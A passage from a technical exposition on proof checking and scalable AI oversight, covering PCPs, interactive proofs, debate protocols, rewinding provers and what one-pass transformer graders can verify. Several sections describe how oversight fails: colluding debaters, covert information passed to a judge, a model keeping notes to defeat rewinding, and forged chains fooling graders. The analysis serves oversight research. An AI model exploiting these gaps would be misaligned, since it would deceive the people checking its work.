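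The constants are a bigger problem in practice. Park and Fan calculate that their own PCP, which uses Dinur's method, needs at least 10^13 reads, enough to read a gigabyte log in full more than a thousand times. This number comes from the known analysis, and nobody has proved that short PCPs need so many reads. The 16-read construction needs far fewer reads but a much longer proof, about 10^18 bits (125 petabytes) for a formula of size one million.

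### The depth of the checker

A checker that reads only a few bits of a proof is not necessarily shallow, because it must also compute which bits to read. In the Hadamard proof, the checker has to add up a random subset of the m equations. This requires computing parities of m bits, which no AC0 circuit of size polynomial in m can do.

*Short PCPs with projection queries* (Ben-Sasson and Viola, 2014) constructs a PCP whose checker needs very little computation to choose which proof bits to read and to decide whether to accept. Once the input is fixed, each bit of each address is a random bit, the negation of a random bit, or a constant. The decision is a 3CNF on the bits that the checker reads. For a computation of T steps, the proof has length T times a power of log T, and the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/n^10.

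The simple decision comes from the Cook–Levin theorem. For every outcome z of the coins, the prover adds the gate values of the circuit that decides test z. The checker also reads these values and tests each gate with a few clauses. The addresses are simple because the main tests read the places α + σ₁, α + σ₂ and so on, where α is a random string and the σ's are fixed, and adding a fixed string modulo 2 only flips some bits of α. The folding test is harder because some random bits choose a path through the rounds, which determines where to read. But the path depends on only O(log r) of the r random bits, so the checker can read the endpoints of all possible paths and use the 3CNF to choose among them.

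In exchange, the verifier makes a power of r reads instead of a constant number, where r is slightly more than log T. Ben-Sasson and Viola left open whether a PCP of this length with constant reads, constant-sized symbols and constant error could also have such simple addresses.

A circuit can also avoid using random coins by running the tests for all outcomes in parallel, since there are only polynomially many. For a fixed input, each test reads fixed positions in the proof, so the circuit can wire those positions directly to the test. If one AND gate combines the results, the whole checker is again a 3CNF, with the same small depth as the tableau's.

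Because a PCP has a gap, the circuit can also combine the results with an approximate majority, which outputs 1 if at least three quarters of the tests pass and 0 if at most half do. AC0 circuits cannot compute an exact majority, but Ajtai proved in 1983 that they can compute an approximate one. Three layers are enough for N tests.

- Each bottom gate is an AND of 4 log₂ N randomly chosen tests. It outputs 1 with probability about N^−1.7 if three quarters of the tests pass, and N^−4 if half of them do.
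- Each middle gate is an OR of N^2.8 bottom gates. It almost certainly outputs 1 in the former case and 0 in the latter.
- The top gate is an AND of N middle gates, which makes errors so rare that some fixed choice of wires works for every pattern of passes and failures.

When Ben-Sasson and Viola's tests feed the bottom AND gates, those gates merge with the ANDs of the 3CNFs, and the circuit has four layers of AND and OR gates.

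### What a PCP adds to a tableau

The tableau already gives every claim in NP an AC0 checker, so PCPs do not let a shallow checker confirm any more of these claims, though they have other advantages.

| | Tableau or routed log | PCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail if the claim is false | at least one | a constant fraction |
| Certificate bits the checker must read | all | a constant number |
| Depth of a circuit that runs every test | constant | constant |
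| Ways to combine the results | AND | AND or approximate majority |
| Prover's work after the run | record it | record it and encode it |

Reading fewer bits saves a great deal of time on a machine that reads them one after another. In a circuit, however, reading one random bit is no shallower than reading all of them. Selecting one of N bits with two-input gates takes depth at least log₂ N, because the result can depend on any of them.

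The number of reads becomes decisive when the certificate is too long to read in full. If a run takes 2^n steps, a polynomial-size circuit is too small to take the whole record as input. In Ben-Sasson and Viola's PCP, a checker with random access to the proof reads only polynomially many bits in n and uses a 3CNF to decide whether to accept. PCPs of this kind exist for every language in NEXP, which is known to be larger than NP.

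The gap also lets a checker that makes mistakes reach the right verdict. Suppose it misjudges 1% of tests at random. With a million windows, it raises about 10,000 alarms on an honest tableau and about as many on a forged one with a single bad window. In a PCP where half the tests fail for a false claim, the alarm rate is about 1% for an honest proof and 50% for a forged one. A checker that runs 100 random tests and rejects after 25 alarms errs less than once in a million times in either case.

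Repetition can protect the tableau in a similar way if the checker's mistakes are independent. If the checker judges every window nine times and takes the majority, the chance of any wrong verdict among a million windows is about 1%, and the depth is still constant. But repetition doesn't help if the checker always misjudges the same windows, because a prover who knows which ones they are can put the fault there. To exploit such mistakes in a PCP, the prover would need the checker to misjudge a large share of the tests.

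Neither certificate helps if the checker applies a wrong rule everywhere. If it always accepts some combination of bits that it should reject, the prover can use that combination in any number of tests, and the gap may vanish.

### What the prover has to do

To create the gap, the prover must encode the whole record. Ben-Sasson and colleagues note that it can do this in polynomial time, but it cannot add the encoding line by line. In the Hadamard tables, changing one bit of the solution changes half of the entries of f. One entry of f is the parity of the whole solution, so an AC0 circuit could not write the table even if it already had the solution. A tableau, in contrast, grows by one row per step, and later steps never change earlier rows.

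The prover must also fix the proof before the checker tosses its coins. In the false system of equations above, a prover who knows which sum the checker will look up, and which random places it will use for self-correction, can choose those few entries to fit. The gap guarantees only that no single proof passes most tests, and a prover who sees the coins first can give different answers for different coins. A checker can prevent this by receiving the whole proof first, by using a cryptographic commitment, or by ordering its questions so that the prover cannot adapt its answers. A circuit that runs every test makes no random choices for the prover to exploit, but it has to read the whole proof.

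Finally, the proof must be about the right input. The tableau for 001 passed every window check when the claim was about 101, and a perfect PCP for the wrong string also passes its internal tests. A standard PCP avoids this problem by letting the checker read the whole input without counting those reads. A PCP of proximity, the type used in composition, counts them. Its checker can reliably reject only inputs that are far from every input for which the claim is true. This is not enough for parity, because flipping one bit of a long string with odd parity makes the claim false, and a checker that reads a few bits will probably miss the change.

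A checker that can read the whole input can close this gap by comparing the input with the encoded copy in the proof. In the Hadamard tables, uᵢ equals f(r) + f(r + eᵢ) for every subset r, where eᵢ is the subset that contains only uᵢ. A circuit can compute this for many r, take an approximate majority, and compare the result with the i-th input bit. One wide AND gate then checks whether all the bits match. This requires the checker to read every input bit, even if it reads only a few bits of the rest of the proof.

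## Claims with no known short certificate, and checking by interaction

A prover can write a tableau or a PCP only for a run short enough to record. Every true claim in NP has such a run, but a claim that no witness exists is harder to certify. The prover could record an exhaustive search, but for a 3CNF with 100 variables the search covers 2^100 assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30. With a PCP the checker could skip most of the reading, but the prover would still have to write the whole proof.

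A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so Cook and Reckhow's theorem about tautologies applies here too. All unsatisfiable formulas have polynomial-length certificates only if NP equals coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ. The same limit covers every claim of the form "no w makes V accept x and w", because the Cook–Levin construction turns each one into the claim that some 3CNF is unsatisfiable.

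This limit is on the length of the certificate, and a stronger checker would not remove it. It applies to formulas in general, so many particular formulas may still have short refutations, and programs called SAT solvers often find them. For example, the first section gave a short proof that a six-vertex graph has no three-colouring. If NP and coNP differ, every certificate system lacks short certificates for some claims of this kind, but it may have them for the claims that matter in practice.

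### Random questions

In an interactive proof, the checker may toss coins and ask the prover questions, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. The proof must still be complete, and sound except with small probability. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, states that polynomial-time checkers of this kind can confirm exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

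The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which treats a formula as a polynomial. It replaces ¬a with 1 − a, a ∨ b with a + b − ab, and AND with multiplication. For example, the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) becomes

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + xy).

The sum of P over the four assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. There are two, because the formula is true exactly when x is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0, which would mean the formula is unsatisfiable. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p.

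1. The checker asks for the polynomial g(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1). The true answer is 2x, but g(0) + g(1) would then be 2. The prover sends 2x − 1 instead, which gives the claimed 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial now implies that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) is 9, although the true value is 10.
3. The checker asks for h(y) = P(5, y). The true answer is 5 + 16y − 16y², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover sends 4 + 17y − 16y², whose values add up to 9.
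4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 3, and works out P(5, 3) = −91 itself. The prover's polynomial gives −89, so the checker rejects.

The checker would have missed the last lie only by picking y = 1, the single point where the two polynomials agree. As in the shorter PCPs, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so for 100 variables and 430 clauses the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 43,000/p. The prime p must exceed 2^100 so that a nonzero count cannot equal 0 modulo p, which makes the probability less than one in 10^25. The prover sends about half a megabyte in total.

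The prover still needs exponential time, because each value of its first polynomial is a sum over 2^99 assignments. The transcript is not a certificate, because a prover who knows the random choices in advance can cheat, as with a PCP. A prover who knew that the checker would pick 5 and then 1 could write a transcript for the false claim above that the checker would accept.

### Shallow checkers that ask questions

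The checker's questions in the sum-check protocol are random numbers, and only its arithmetic requires depth. The prover can attach a gate-by-gate record of that arithmetic, so an AC0 circuit can do the checking, with rounds of interaction making up for its limited depth.

In *Verifying and Decoding in Constant Depth* (2007), Goldwasser, Gutfreund, Healy, Kaufman and Rothblum proved that any interactive proof with k rounds can be converted into one with k + O(1) rounds in which NC0 circuits compute the checker's messages and its verdict. Since IP = PSPACE, every claim in PSPACE has a proof of this kind. The chance of accepting a false claim is a constant that cannot be made arbitrarily small, because the verdict depends on a constant number of bits and a lucky guess can satisfy it. An AC0 checker can reduce this chance by running many copies of the protocol in parallel and accepting only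 if all pass.

Their method is to hand part of the checker's own computation to the prover in disguise. Parity gives a small example of the idea. A prover claims that the string x₁ … xₙ has parity 1. The checker tosses a secret coin and picks secret random bits r₁ … rₙ, with r₀ = 0. It then sends the string y, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2:

- on heads, yᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ ⊕ xᵢ
- on tails, yᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ

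The prover replies with the parity of y. The random bits cancel in pairs, so the reply should be rₙ ⊕ 1 on heads and rₙ on tails. If x has parity 1, an honest prover always passes. If x has parity 0, then for any given y, the replies that pass on heads and on tails are opposite bits. Since y is uniformly random in both cases, the prover cannot tell which way the coin fell and fails half the time.

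Each bit of y depends on four bits, and the verdict depends on three. The message to the prover depends on the whole string, whereas the output of an NC0 circuit that only reads a certificate does not depend on most of it. The prover sends one bit, rather than the n bits of the running parities. The same masking works for products in A5, with random group elements in place of the random bits.

In Shamir's theorem the prover may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed interactive proofs in which the honest prover is also efficient. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the result for circuits of size S and depth D that a simple procedure can generate. The prover takes time polynomial in S. To reduce the error to 2^−σ, the checker takes time proportional to σ(n + D), up to powers of log S. The protocol starts at the output and uses sum-check to reduce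 a claim about each layer of gates to a claim about the layer below, until it reaches the input. Because it needs at least one round per layer, it saves the checker much work when the circuit is large and shallow, but little when the circuit is one long chain.

### A dispute over one step

A second prover can greatly reduce the computation needed to check a claim. Suppose a claimant says a string has parity 1 and a challenger says it has parity 0. They agree that the running parity before the first bit is 0, but disagree on the running parity after the last bit. The checker asks both for the running parity halfway through. If they agree there, their dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Each further question halves the disputed stretch.

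The forged running parities for 10110100 in the earlier example take three rounds.

| Round | Position asked about | Claimant's parity | Challenger's parity | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The checker now reads the sixth bit, which is 1. Both sides accept that the parity before it was 1, so the parity after it is 0, and the claimant loses. A run of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps takes 20 rounds and again leaves a single step to check. Checking the full list of running parities would take about 4.2 million clauses.

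The same bisection works for any recorded run. If the machine's state is too large to send, each side can send a short cryptographic fingerprint of it and reveal only the cells that the disputed step reads or writes. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but bisecting them takes only polynomially many rounds. This is the core of *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes that two AI models argue before a human judge. It proves that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

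A single prover can achieve at least that much, but debate makes the judge's work simpler. Debate also requires a strong assumption about the provers. Chen and colleagues point out that it needs two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. In the example above, the challenger must know the correct parity at every position it is asked about, and if both sides collude, the false claim stands.

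### Steps that only a person or a database can settle

Some steps in a program rely on an outside source instead of a computation. For example, the program may need to know whether a lawyer would consider a contract clause fair, or what a database contains. Complexity theorists model such a source as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but whose inner workings they cannot see. A proof system relativises if it works for every oracle.

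Bisection relativises because the dispute ends at a single step, and if that step is an oracle query, the checker can make the query itself. Sum-check does not relativise. It needs a formula for every step so that it can substitute numbers such as 5 and 3 for true and false, but an oracle is defined only on strings of bits and cannot answer a query whose first entry is 5.

People's answers also vary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) handle this by treating each answer as a coin with an unknown bias. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol. At each step the claimant states the probability that the next bit of the run is 1, the two sides jointly draw a random number, and that number fixes the bit. The challenger can stop the debate at any step. The checker then samples that step repeatedly, and the claimant loses if the stated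 probability is off by at least 1/(4d). The number of samples is

192d² log 100, where d = 150K, rounded up.

K is the most the outcome can shift per unit of error in the oracle's probabilities. For K = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula, which comes from a worst-case proof, gives about 20 million samples. The number of samples does not grow with the length of the run, but it grows with the square of K. If the outcome requires 1,000 separate judgements all to be "yes", K can be as high as 1,000, and the formula gives about 20 trillion samples.

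Holland and colleagues have a different objection. The tolerance lets the claimant choose among many acceptable probabilities, and the claimant can use that choice to pass other information to the judge. They show that the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct.

### Why one prover is not enough in general

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer approves every one. If two provers disagree about whether it is acceptable, the challenger names a clause it says the lawyer would reject, and the checker asks the lawyer about that clause alone. With a single prover, there is no challenger to point out a bad clause.

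In any protocol where an honest prover can always convince the checker that a fully approved contract is acceptable, a cheating prover can exploit the same strategy. If the lawyer rejects one clause, chosen at random, the cheating prover acts as if the lawyer had approved everything. The checker then sees exactly what it would see with a good contract, unless it asks about the rejected clause. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, a checker that asks 100 questions notices at most 10% of the time, and it must ask at least 667 to catch the fraud two times out of three. Cryptography doesn't help, because the cheating prover does no hard computation.

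Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method avoids this problem for all oracle computations. Their proof uses a random function as the oracle. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the result rules out protocols with a much faster checker, even if they use interaction and only need to withstand cheaters that run in polynomial time.

Chiesa and colleagues offer one way around the limit, in which the oracle cryptographically signs each answer. A circuit can check these signatures, so every step becomes an ordinary computation, and the prover can certify the whole run without the checker asking anything. The checker has to trust whoever holds the signing key. The prover still needs a genuine signed answer for every question, so this approach saves time for the checker but not for the prover.

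### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the limit a different way, by restricting the computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. If a changed answer leads the program to make different queries later, the definition applies to the new queries.

In their simplest protocol for this case, the prover runs the program, records every question and answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree, a fingerprint that lets it reveal any entry later but not alter one. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the program accepts given these answers. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the real oracle those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the sample misses them all with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that the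 output is still right. For a million judgements and ε = 1%, the checker asks 200 questions.

Their four protocols use the following resources, up to constants and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels when later questions depend on earlier answers, and 2^−σ is the chance of error in the first two rows.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Sound against |
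|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | D | any prover |
| Robust, later questions depend on answers | σd/ε | dD | any prover |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | constant | polynomial-time provers |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | log n | polynomial-time provers |

The single question in the last row is for the polynomial's value at a random point, which usually corresponds to no real question. A person cannot answer such a question. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but somebody has to evaluate the extension.

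The contract is not robust, since one rejected clause changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust, but it does not help here. With a panel for each of the 1,000 clauses, changing half of one panel's votes can flip the result. Those votes are one in 2,000 of the total, however large the panels are. The protocol would then need more than 4,000 questions, compared with 1,000 for asking one lawyer about every clause. Robustness suits judgements that combine many answers, such as a score or a majority, but not those that a single flaw can decide.

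### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model on the checker's own hardware, the checker can save the model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of the hash tree. The prover computes an encoded record of the run but does not send it. For each place it wants to read in the record, the checker restores the prover to the moment when the record was finished and asks for that place alone. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot adapt its answer to them and has to behave like a fixed written proof.

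For robust computations, the checker must still ask a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, but after one pass over the circuit to prepare, its running time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. The prover's time is linear in the size of the circuit, and the guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see the lack of cryptography as an advantage because recent AI-discovered results, still under review, would, if correct, give faster attacks on some standard assumptions.

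The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere the checker does not also rewind. An AI agent with access to files or a network could do this.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels, and the circuit took a majority vote over many random choices of pixels. As the number of votes grew from 256 to about 67 million, the checker's median number of oracle questions stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the checker took about an eighth as long as evaluating the circuit directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. However, Guan and colleagues note that a checker could estimate such a majority without a prover by sampling votes itself, using about as many oracle questions. They also chose the 50 images for their robustness, so the experiment measures the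 protocol's running time and oracle use but gives little evidence of how often real tasks are robust.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate needs a challenger who can find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, where this fails. The conclusion is false, and the challenger may know it, but nobody can tell which step is wrong.

Factoring is an example. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, and a claimant says that N is prime. The claimant divides the possible divisors up to √N into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a divisor of N. The challenger can quickly find out that N is not prime by running a standard test, but the test does not reveal a factor. To win, the challenger must pick the range that contains the smaller prime, then the right tenth of that range, and so on for about 300 rounds, after which the checker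 tries one division. A challenger who could do this could factor N, and guessing succeeds about once in 10^300 attempts.

In this case the test that shows N is not prime is a short computation, so the challenger can submit a record of it as a certificate. Someone whose evidence is long experience or a sense that the argument must be wrong has no such record to submit.

According to Chiesa and colleagues, Barnes suggested that debates may need to be limited to small arguments, whose steps the challenger can search. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different remedy, prover–estimator debate. The challenger gives a probability for each step instead of having to point to the false one, and the claimant has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. When 1,000 steps each look 99.9% certain, the challenger can report those probabilities and point out that the conclusion has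 only a 37% chance of being true if the steps are independent.

This remedy requires a stability assumption, which the same example violates. If each step is 99.8% certain, the conclusion has a 14% chance of being true, and if each step is certain, so is the conclusion. The outcome depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point, which a human judge cannot measure reliably. The single-prover protocols need no challenger, because the verifier looks for the flaw by asking random questions, but their robustness requirement also excludes long chains.

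A recorded run of polynomial length does not have this problem. The machine's rules and the input determine every row of the tableau, so a challenger can rerun the program and compare the correct table with the claimant's at any point. If the run also depends on a witness, the claimant must write it in the top row, and the challenger can start from there. The challenger can also check the top row and every window without rerunning the program. Either method takes about as much work as the claimant did. The length limit matters because the search for a factor of N also follows precise rules, but its record would have about 10^300 steps, and neither side could write it out or rerun it.

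In an informal argument, the claimant chooses the intermediate statements, and no rule determines what they should be. A challenger who reached the opposite conclusion by another route has no corresponding statements to compare them with, and so must judge each one on its merits. Judging a single statement may be as hard as answering the original question.

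## What a one-pass transformer grader can check in theory

Many AI graders are language models that read a worked solution once and give a verdict, with no second prover and no chance to ask questions. Because such a model has a fixed number of layers, circuit theory partly explains how hard a single step can be before the grader can no longer judge it.

### One forward pass as a circuit

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates all the lists in two stages. In the attention stage, the model scores the other tokens for each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of numbers from the other tokens' lists. In the feed-forward stage, a small network updates each list separately. After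 the last layer, the final token's list determines the next token, which can be a verdict. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can compute a forward pass over n tokens if every number has O(log n) bits. The vector at each position can then take only polynomially many values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can replace the feed-forward network. Other tables give the attention score for each pair of positions. Attention's weighted average requires adding n numbers, which majority gates can do in constant depth. The number of layers doesn't grow with n, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

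A number with log₂ n bits can record any position in a text of n tokens. GPT-3's input limit is 2,048 tokens, which requires 11 bits, and real models use 16 or 32. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

TC0 probably excludes the problem of deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". A one-pass transformer cannot solve this problem for inputs of every length unless TC0 equals P. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, a real model may still solve such problems at the lengths people use.

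If the number of bits used for each number stays fixed as the text gets longer, the transformer is weaker still. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that AC0 circuits can then compute a forward pass. The reason is that rounding limits how high the transformer can count. If a computer adds up ones in the standard 16-bit format and rounds after each addition, the total gets stuck at 2,048, because the format cannot hold 2,049. In the 32-bit format, the total gets stuck at about 16.8 million. Most texts are too short to reach that limit, so TC0 is the safer estimate of what a real grader might do.

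Both bounds are close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in AC0 at constant precision and everything in TC0 at logarithmic precision, if the lists of numbers may grow polynomially with n. Transformers can therefore run every AC0 checker in the earlier sections, including the one for tableaux. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that reads a TC0 circuit as text and evaluates it on an input, so a grader could receive its checking procedure in the prompt. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

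### How a chain of thought escapes the bounds

Neither bound applies to a model that reads a long stretch of its own output. When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing T tokens takes T sequential passes. Li and colleagues show that a constant-precision transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. It can write the value of one gate per token, and these values form the certificate that a prover would supply for the same circuit. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with one idealised form of attention solve exactly the problems in P when they have logarithmic precision and write polynomially many tokens.

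A short chain doesn't help in the same way. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each either 0 or 1, before its answer. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. If the chain has O(log n) tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains is at most a power of n, so the circuit has polynomial size and constant depth. In theory, a grader that writes a one-line comment before its verdict can therefore still be simulated by a constant-depth circuit.

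### A transformer that checks running parities

A two-layer transformer can check a list of running parities. Its input is the string x₁ … xₙ, a separator that stands for the parity 0, the prover's list y₁ … yₙ, and a final token where the verdict appears.

In the first layer, the position that holds yᵢ needs two other values. One attention head (a layer can run several attention stages side by side) copies xᵢ, and another copies yᵢ₋₁ from the previous token. Both can find their targets by position. The feed-forward network then adds the three bits to get s, which is even exactly when the step is correct, and computes

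v = s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2).

This flag is 0 when s is 0 or 2, and 1 when s is 1 or 3. The operation max(0, ·) is the standard one in feed-forward networks.

In the second layer, the final position has to find out whether any flag is 1. It gives flagged entries a score of 10 and the others a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so a single flag among 1,000 entries gets a weight of

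22,026 / (22,026 + 999) ≈ 0.96.

The weighted average of the flags is then 0.96, compared with 0 if there is no fault. The feed-forward network rejects if the average is above one half or if another head detects that yₙ is not 1. For a million entries, the score must be about 14 instead of 10. If the final position weighted all entries equally, one fault among a million would change the average by only a millionth, and rounding could easily hide it.

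On the earlier forged list for 10110100, the sum at the sixth entry is 3, so the flag is 1 and the transformer rejects. The same design works for products in the group A5 if a table of 3,600 products replaces the formula.

### What the certificate has to look like

This design works because attention can find the two values that each step depends on. In a written solution, attention could also find them by a label, such as the number of an earlier line. Some records look complete but lack this property. For example, if the prover wrote "changed" or "same" after each bit instead of the new parity, the grader could check every entry against its bit but would have to count the changes to find the parity.

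He and colleagues state the condition that each step must be a shallow consequence of the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. The bound on earlier steps is stricter than necessary for a TC0 grader. For example, such a grader can check a line that sums all the earlier entries, because it can add many numbers in constant depth.

Each inference must also be simple enough for a constant-depth circuit to check. A TC0 grader can check a step that multiplies two 300-digit numbers, but a constant-precision grader would also need the running totals and carries written out. Neither may be able to check a step such as "so the graph has no three-colouring", even though it refers to only one earlier line.

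The certificate also has to fit into the model's input. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit. At one token per bit, that is enough for a string of almost 128,000 bits and its running parities. A tableau with one token per cell would fit only if the run had at most 503 steps. If the list of parities is too long, a program can split it into pieces that overlap by one entry, have the grader check each piece in a separate pass, and accept only if every piece passes. Splitting is harder for a solution whose steps refer to distant lines.

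Finally, all these limits assume that the grader doesn't write a long chain of reasoning. A grader that wrote one could work through the missing steps itself, but it would need many more passes.

### Checking a deduction and finding one

The same reasoning applies to logical deductions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, represent a deduction as a path in a directed graph whose vertices are statements and whose edges are valid inferences. To check a proposed path, a circuit looks up every pair of neighbouring statements in parallel to confirm that each is an edge. It also confirms that the path starts at the premise and ends at the conclusion. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking a deduction is in TC0, so a one-pass transformer can do it.

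Finding a deduction appears to be harder than checking one. If every inference needs only one earlier statement, the task is directed reachability, which is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve by guessing with O(log n) memory. No TC0 circuit can solve it unless TC0 equals NL. If some inferences need several statements at once, as in "if A and B, then C", the task is as hard as any problem in P. Such a deduction can branch, but the prover can list the derived statements in order, and the grader can check that each one's premises appear earlier in the list.

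The lemma assumes that the valid inferences are either listed in the input or learned by the model in training. A proof in ordinary prose has no such list, so the grader has to judge whether each line follows from the ones before, and the lemma does not cover how hard that is. Feng and colleagues use the lemma to motivate a training method in which several models learn from each other's answers. Their experiments measure gains in accuracy on mathematics problems and do not test the lemma.

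### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues ask how much a transformer can do without its chain of thought. For a task with random inputs of length n, they define the ceiling, shallowₙ(d, s), as the highest accuracy that any randomised TC0-type circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s can reach. The limits d and s must be fixed in advance, because a circuit of unlimited size could store all the answers.

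Their basic lemma is that a procedure with a constant number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit, even with some shallow processing between passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This covers a model that answers at once, one that revises a draft a fixed number of times, and a panel of five graders that vote. The lemma leads to three theorems, which hold however the model was trained.

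By the necessity theorem, replacing a model's chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler words or a copy of the question, lowers the model's accuracy to the ceiling or below. The proof is that the answer no longer depends on the original chain, so the passes that wrote the chain contribute nothing and only a shallow procedure remains.

The depth theorem described earlier bounds how closely a shallow circuit can imitate the chains of a successful model. It follows from the necessity theorem, because a shallow imitation is one possible replacement for those chains. If the imitation were close, the model would lose little accuracy by using it, and a shallow procedure would then exceed the accuracy ceiling.

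The locality theorem is about the last pass, in which the model reads its finished chain and outputs an answer. This pass is a shallow circuit, so whenever the model's answer is correct, a shallow circuit can compute it from the question and the chain.

However, an answer head can read the correct answer from a chain without checking the chain, as an example from He and colleagues shows. For A5 sequences, their chain lists the running products and then repeats the last one 2n + 1 times. One hand-coded answer head outputs the most common element in the chain. Another first checks that each running product follows from the previous one, and outputs a fixed element if any step fails. Both are always right on intact chains. When the tokens are shuffled, the first head still scores 1.000, while the second falls to between 0.015 and 0.018, about chance.

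The first head would be useless as a grader because a prover could make it output any element by repeating that element often enough. The second head does check the steps. A model that answers well from its own honest chains may work like either head, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether it would detect a forged step.

### What the A5 ceiling assumes

The ceiling for random A5 sequences, the guessing rate of 1/60 plus a tiny term, depends on a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 does not contain NC1. The usual conjecture implies that every TC0 circuit family fails on A5 products at infinitely many input lengths. He and colleagues assume that every family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Under the usual conjecture, their bound would hold at infinitely many lengths, which they consider enough for their conclusions.

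The assumption only requires that each circuit fail on some input, whereas the ceiling concerns random inputs. To connect the two, the proof picks random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ in a sequence g₁, …, gₙ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new sequence is uniformly random, and its product is h₀⁻¹yhₙ, where y is the original product. A circuit that guesses the products of random sequences slightly better than chance can therefore be run many times on randomized versions of a single sequence. The correct answer need not be the most common guess, so a larger circuit compares the frequencies of all 60 guesses with a stored pattern of the first circuit's typical errors. Only the correct answer fits the pattern, because A5 has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial group.

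At constant precision, the theorems need no conjecture. Parity takes the place of A5, and its average-case lower bound for AC0 is a theorem.

A circuit's accuracy also depends on the distribution of inputs. If nearly all sequences contain at most three elements other than the identity (the operation that changes nothing), a TC0 circuit can find and multiply those elements, so its accuracy is close to 1 even though it would fail on other sequences. A prover may choose the hard cases, so a grader's high average accuracy on typical solutions gives little protection against deliberate forgery.

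### Small transformers on group products

He et al. trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from scratch on group products. Some learned to write out the running products before the answer, and others had to answer in one pass. With this chain of running products, the four-layer models scored 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the chance rate of 1/60 ≈ 0.0167. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

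The models without a chain were trained to output the correct running product at every position, which is the strongest help available short of letting them write. Even so, they computed it correctly only up to a limit that the theorem does not specify: about 8 elements for two-layer models, about 30 for four-layer models and about 110 for eight-layer models, regardless of input length.

Comparing the groups shows that training may fail to find a shallow circuit even when one exists. The table gives results for four-layer models on inputs of 128 elements. Z60 is addition on a 60-minute clock, and S5 contains all 120 shuffles of five cards. Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs one of the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with a number from 0 to 4.

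| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Trained without a chain | Trained with a chain, then erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 | about 1/60 |
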